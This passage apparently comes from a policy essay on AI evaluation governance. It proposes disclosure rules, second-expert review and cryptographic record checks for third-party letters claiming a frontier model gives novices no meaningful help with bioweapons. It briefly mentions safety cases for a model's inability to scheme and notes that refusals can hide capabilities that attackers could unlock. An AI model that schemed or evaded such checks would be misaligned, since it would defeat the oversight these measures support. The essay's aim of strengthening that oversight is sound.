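5. What else could change a reader's mind? The assessor lists any access the developer refused, the fee and other ties, the developer's instructions, and the changes made after the developer read a draft.

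The safeguards matter because a model that refuses every question will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals. SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that an assessor can explain this briefly, without revealing anything that would help someone build a weapon. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. On one group of protein-design tasks, the model still refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions. SecureBio also reported that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards.

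A duty to disclose every draft would probably drive discussions off the record, as it did in American courts before 2010, so the fifth question covers only drafts the developer saw. If the biosecurity firm wrote "inconclusive" and changed it to "no meaningful help" after the developer's comments, the regulator should know about the change.

The developer would separately sign a list of every assessment it started on the same question, because the assessor may not know about the others.

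A letter also needs an expiry condition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it, since developers are trying to build some of the abilities their safety cases assume are missing. For the biosecurity letter, new laboratory tools or a more capable version of the model would be obvious reasons to reassess it.

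### What existing standards cover

Much of this schedule already exists in a voluntary standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, results, comparison groups and interpretation. Most have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For a human comparison group, the tester must at least report the number of people and their qualifications, and for full credit must also report how they were recruited.

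Under one criterion, a developer must explain what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In the sample answer, an invented developer tells British and American government institutes beforehand that any three of five results would raise the model's risk rating. One such result is an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance. This commitment makes it hard for the developer to redefine "meaningful" after seeing the scores.

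Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025, before the STREAM standard existed, against its criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or full details of elicitation.

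Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much an omitted detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In the second example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. However, on one test the experts had faced the harder format.

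STREAM has limits as a legal rule. It measures the quality of reporting, so a developer can comply fully while describing a terrible test. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for a model, and has only preliminary guidance on trials with human volunteers, such as the biosecurity firm's. None of its criteria requires disclosure of the assessor's fee, the developer's instructions or a list of unfiled assessments.

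Other standards fill some of the gaps. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, covers conflicts of interest and limits on access and publication. Evaluation Cards, a community project for publishing test results, lists technical settings that developers should disclose, such as how much reasoning the model could do and which version of the testing software they used.

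### Three kinds of reader

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological evaluations. The public would generally see the research question, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main results and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and fully specified threats would go to trusted networks, which include government agencies and other developers. Training data, private test sets and specific model weaknesses would stay with the few people responsible for managing the risk.

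This sorts information sensibly by danger, but it lets the developer decide whom to trust. A regulator needs a right to the data. The biosecurity letter claims that a model *lacks* an ability, and the Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer makes this kind of claim, partly so that outsiders can review it.

Under the suggested rule, the regulator would also appoint a second expert with security clearance and no ties to the developer or the first assessor. This person would recheck the analysis and explain in plain language whether the data support the conclusion.

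| Material | Public | Regulator | Cleared second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Description of what is missing | Full copy | Whatever bears on the conclusion |
| Security details, such as an unrepaired way around a safeguard | Description at first, and more after a repair | Account of the weakness and its severity, with a right to inspect the rest | Full details in a secure system |
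| Dangerous biological information | Harmless or redacted sample | Summary, with a right to read the rest in a secure room | Tasks, answers and transcripts in a secure room |

The regulator would keep copies of trade secrets but not of weapons-related tasks, because a leak of the tasks would be far more harmful.

### Checking what stays secret

For each redaction, the developer would describe the kind of material removed, its length, the reason for removing it, and whether it affects the conclusion. Readers would then know where the gaps are, though they still couldn't tell whether the description is honest.

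A neutral reviewer could compare the full and redacted versions and restore anything the developer had no good reason to remove. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for such disputes, and want the auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair. Comparing the versions can catch a developer that labels criticism a trade secret, but it would not reveal the two excluded novices if the assessor left them out of the full report as well.

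On-site inspection allows a more thorough check, because the second expert can ask to see the original score sheets and question the people who ran the trial. The expert must be able to keep notes, even if they have to stay in a locked room. An inspection still can't prove that the firm has no records elsewhere.

Cryptography can help with the narrower problem of showing that nobody altered the records after the trial. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash. On the day the trial ends, the firm could publish a hash of its records while keeping the records secret. An inspector could later recalculate the hash to confirm that the records had not changed. If the records were short, the firm would need to add secret random text before hashing them, or an outsider could discover a score by hashing every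 plausible one until a hash matched.

The firm can also combine the hashes of 2,000 transcripts into a single hash. To show that a particular transcript was in the set, it would reveal that transcript and at most 11 other hashes, but none of the other 1,999 transcripts. This works well with random sampling. If the firm had graded 5% of the transcripts wrongly, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would choose the sample only after the firm had published the combined hash, so the firm could not alter the selected transcripts first.

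A hash does not show that the records were true or complete when the firm made them. A hash of the model's files also does not prove that volunteers used that model or that the developer later released it. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models. A stronger method is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it has loaded. If the chip is trustworthy, this could link a particular model to a particular test, but it would not reveal a different model running on other machines.

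Testing a model in a secure enclave could keep the model hidden from the assessor and the assessor's questions hidden from the developer. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing inside. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside normal use.

### When something is missing

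If a favourable attestation lacked part of its basis, the regulator would presume that it deserved little weight and send the developer and the assessor a list of the gaps. They would have perhaps 21 days to supply the missing data, show the data to the second expert, or explain why they can't. The developer could not rely on the attestation in the meantime.

The firm could use this period to explain an obvious omission or add a missing table. It could also offer a new analysis, but would have to label it as new, because an assessor who tries enough calculations after seeing the results will usually find a reassuring one. Once the firm has disclosed everything, the presumption no longer applies, and the letter gets whatever weight, if any, the data support.

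If the developer refuses even a secure reading without a good reason, the regulator should disregard the letter. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, as existing auditing standards allow. The presumption would not apply to warnings.

Where the law lets developers release models without approval, the regulator would need at least one other power, such as the authority to test the model itself or to forbid the developer from advertising the attestation.

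Penalties should apply to both the developer and the assessor if they knowingly or recklessly make false statements about the basis. For honest mistakes, the rule should instead encourage prompt corrections. A useful model is SecureBio's policy of publishing errata when it finds errors in its reports or changes its opinion.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than developers and may decline the riskiest work if they face disproportionate liability. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. Fines could therefore depend on the assessor's fee and the developer's revenue, and a dishonest assessor could also lose its accreditation.

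### More evidence for higher stakes

Fully investigating every claim would waste scarce experts' time on minor risks. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical duration | What auditors examine | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system and a limited amount of internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
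| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal safety cases, test logs and staff interviews, with some tests repeated | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

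The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, it described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. If a law required AAL-4 now, nobody could honestly certify that a developer had met it.

These levels describe audits of whole companies and their systems, so they can't be assigned to a single letter, but they can guide how much access a regulator demands. Access should be deeper the more harm a false claim would cause and the more the safety case depends on that claim. If well-tested safeguards also supported the developer's argument, a weak trial of novices would matter less. In the invented case, the letter is the only support for the second sub-claim and the possible harm is a biological attack, so the regulator should demand access comparable to AAL-2, with the second expert reading all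 of the trial data.

### Delay, leaks and box-ticking

Developers will object that this takes too long, and a thorough outside review can be slow, as the four person-months spent on DeepMind's safety case suggest. Writing down the basis should take much less time, because a careful assessor already has most of it. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. The second expert's work would take longer, but that expert could read the plan before the trial and be ready when the results arrive. A million-dollar audit would cost at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to fall under Illinois's audit law.

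Leaks are a stronger objection, since every additional reader adds some risk. Using a secure room and very few cleared readers reduces that risk but can't eliminate it. The regulator has to weigh the remaining risk against the danger of releasing a model based on a trial that nobody outside the firm and the developer has examined. For a few exceptionally dangerous tasks, even the second expert might see only the method and the scores. The regulator should then give the letter less weight, and the developer may need to rely on stronger safeguards.

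Box-ticking is another risk, as the patent office found with its old interference rules. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent it by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask what experience the question-writers had, rather than simply how the developer created a test. That makes empty answers easier to spot. The second expert must still judge whether the evidence supports the claim, not just whether every question has an answer. Reed and colleagues found that even applying STREAM unavoidably required some subjective judgement.

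### Too few experts

Requiring two experts looks unrealistic when few people understand both weapons biology and frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation, training for university researchers, and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists for particular tasks. These measures would take time, so until then regulators should require second opinions only for claims about catastrophic harm, and accept some disclosed conflicts of interest in junior specialists that they would not accept in a lead assessor.

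Regulators may also be unable to interpret the data themselves. An official can easily spot missing scores but needs help judging whether a harmless laboratory task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. The second expert provides that help and should follow the same disclosure schedule, because otherwise the regulator will only have replaced one unexplained opinion with another.

### Competing on leniency

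Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to license private organizations to verify AI systems against official standards. Scholl responded that these organizations would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. People who buy a building usually want it to meet the fire code, but some buyers of AI might welcome a lenient verifier because other people would bear much of the harm.

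Disclosure makes it easier to see when an evaluation firm has tested a model less thoroughly than it should have. If one firm spent 60 hours trying to bring out a model's abilities and its competitor spent three, the regulator could give the first firm's conclusions more weight. A developer that needed the regulator's confidence would then have a reason to hire the more careful firm. That incentive disappears if the regulator accepts either firm's work, or if the developer can release the model whatever the regulator concludes.

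Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from choosing the most compliant one. Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better methods. As a compromise, the developer could choose the first assessor and the regulator the second, who would be paid from a levy on all developers. For less serious claims, the regulator could send a random quarter of favourable letters for a second opinion. A firm that did inadequate work on ten such letters would then have a 94% chance of having at least one checked.

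This answers only part of Scholl's argument, because the first assessor would still depend on the developer for future work. Brundage and colleagues share the concern and called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

### The biosecurity letter, rewritten

The hypothetical trial of 40 novices shows what a compliant letter would contain. The additional details here are invented too.

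1. Purpose: the trial supports the second sub-claim, that the model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon. Before recruiting anyone, the firm told the regulator that it would treat an increase of ten percentage points in the success rate as meaningful.
2. Method: the firm identifies the model by version and hash, and reports that the developer had switched off its refusals. It assigned 20 volunteers at random to the model and 20 to a search engine, and gave each eight hours. The tasks used harmless materials, and the firm explains why it considers each one a fair substitute for a dangerous step. It spent 60 hours developing instructions to help volunteers use the model well.
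3. Results: five people in the model group and two in the search group completed the hardest task. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +38 by Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for comparing two proportions. Without the two successful volunteers who had taken a biology course, the difference is seven points and the interval runs from −16 to +30. The firm asked all 40 volunteers about their education, so that it did not look for reasons to exclude only the successful ones.
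4. Other specialists: nine out of ten trained biologists completed the hardest task with only a search engine, so it was not impossible. One of the firm's three scientists thought that the exclusions were unjustified.
5. Everything else: the developer paid $400,000, whatever the result, which was 30% of the firm's revenue that year. It refused a request to test the model with laboratory software. After reading a draft, it persuaded the firm to replace "inconclusive" with "no meaningful help".

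The public version would include the group sizes, results, exclusions, funding and limitations. It would omit the task descriptions, with a note that the firm had removed nine pages because they identified steps in making a pathogen. The second expert would read those pages in a secure room and examine the original score sheets.

With all this disclosed, the firm could not credibly conclude that the model gives "no meaningful help", because both confidence intervals include increases well above the firm's own ten-point limit. The trial would have needed about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. In an accurate letter, the firm would report that the trial did not establish a difference but was too small to rule out a large one.

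Disclosing the firm's data would overcome the presumption, but the letter would still give the second sub-claim little support. The developer could pay for a larger trial, or stop relying on the claim that the model is unhelpful and try to show instead that its safeguards prevent novices from getting help.
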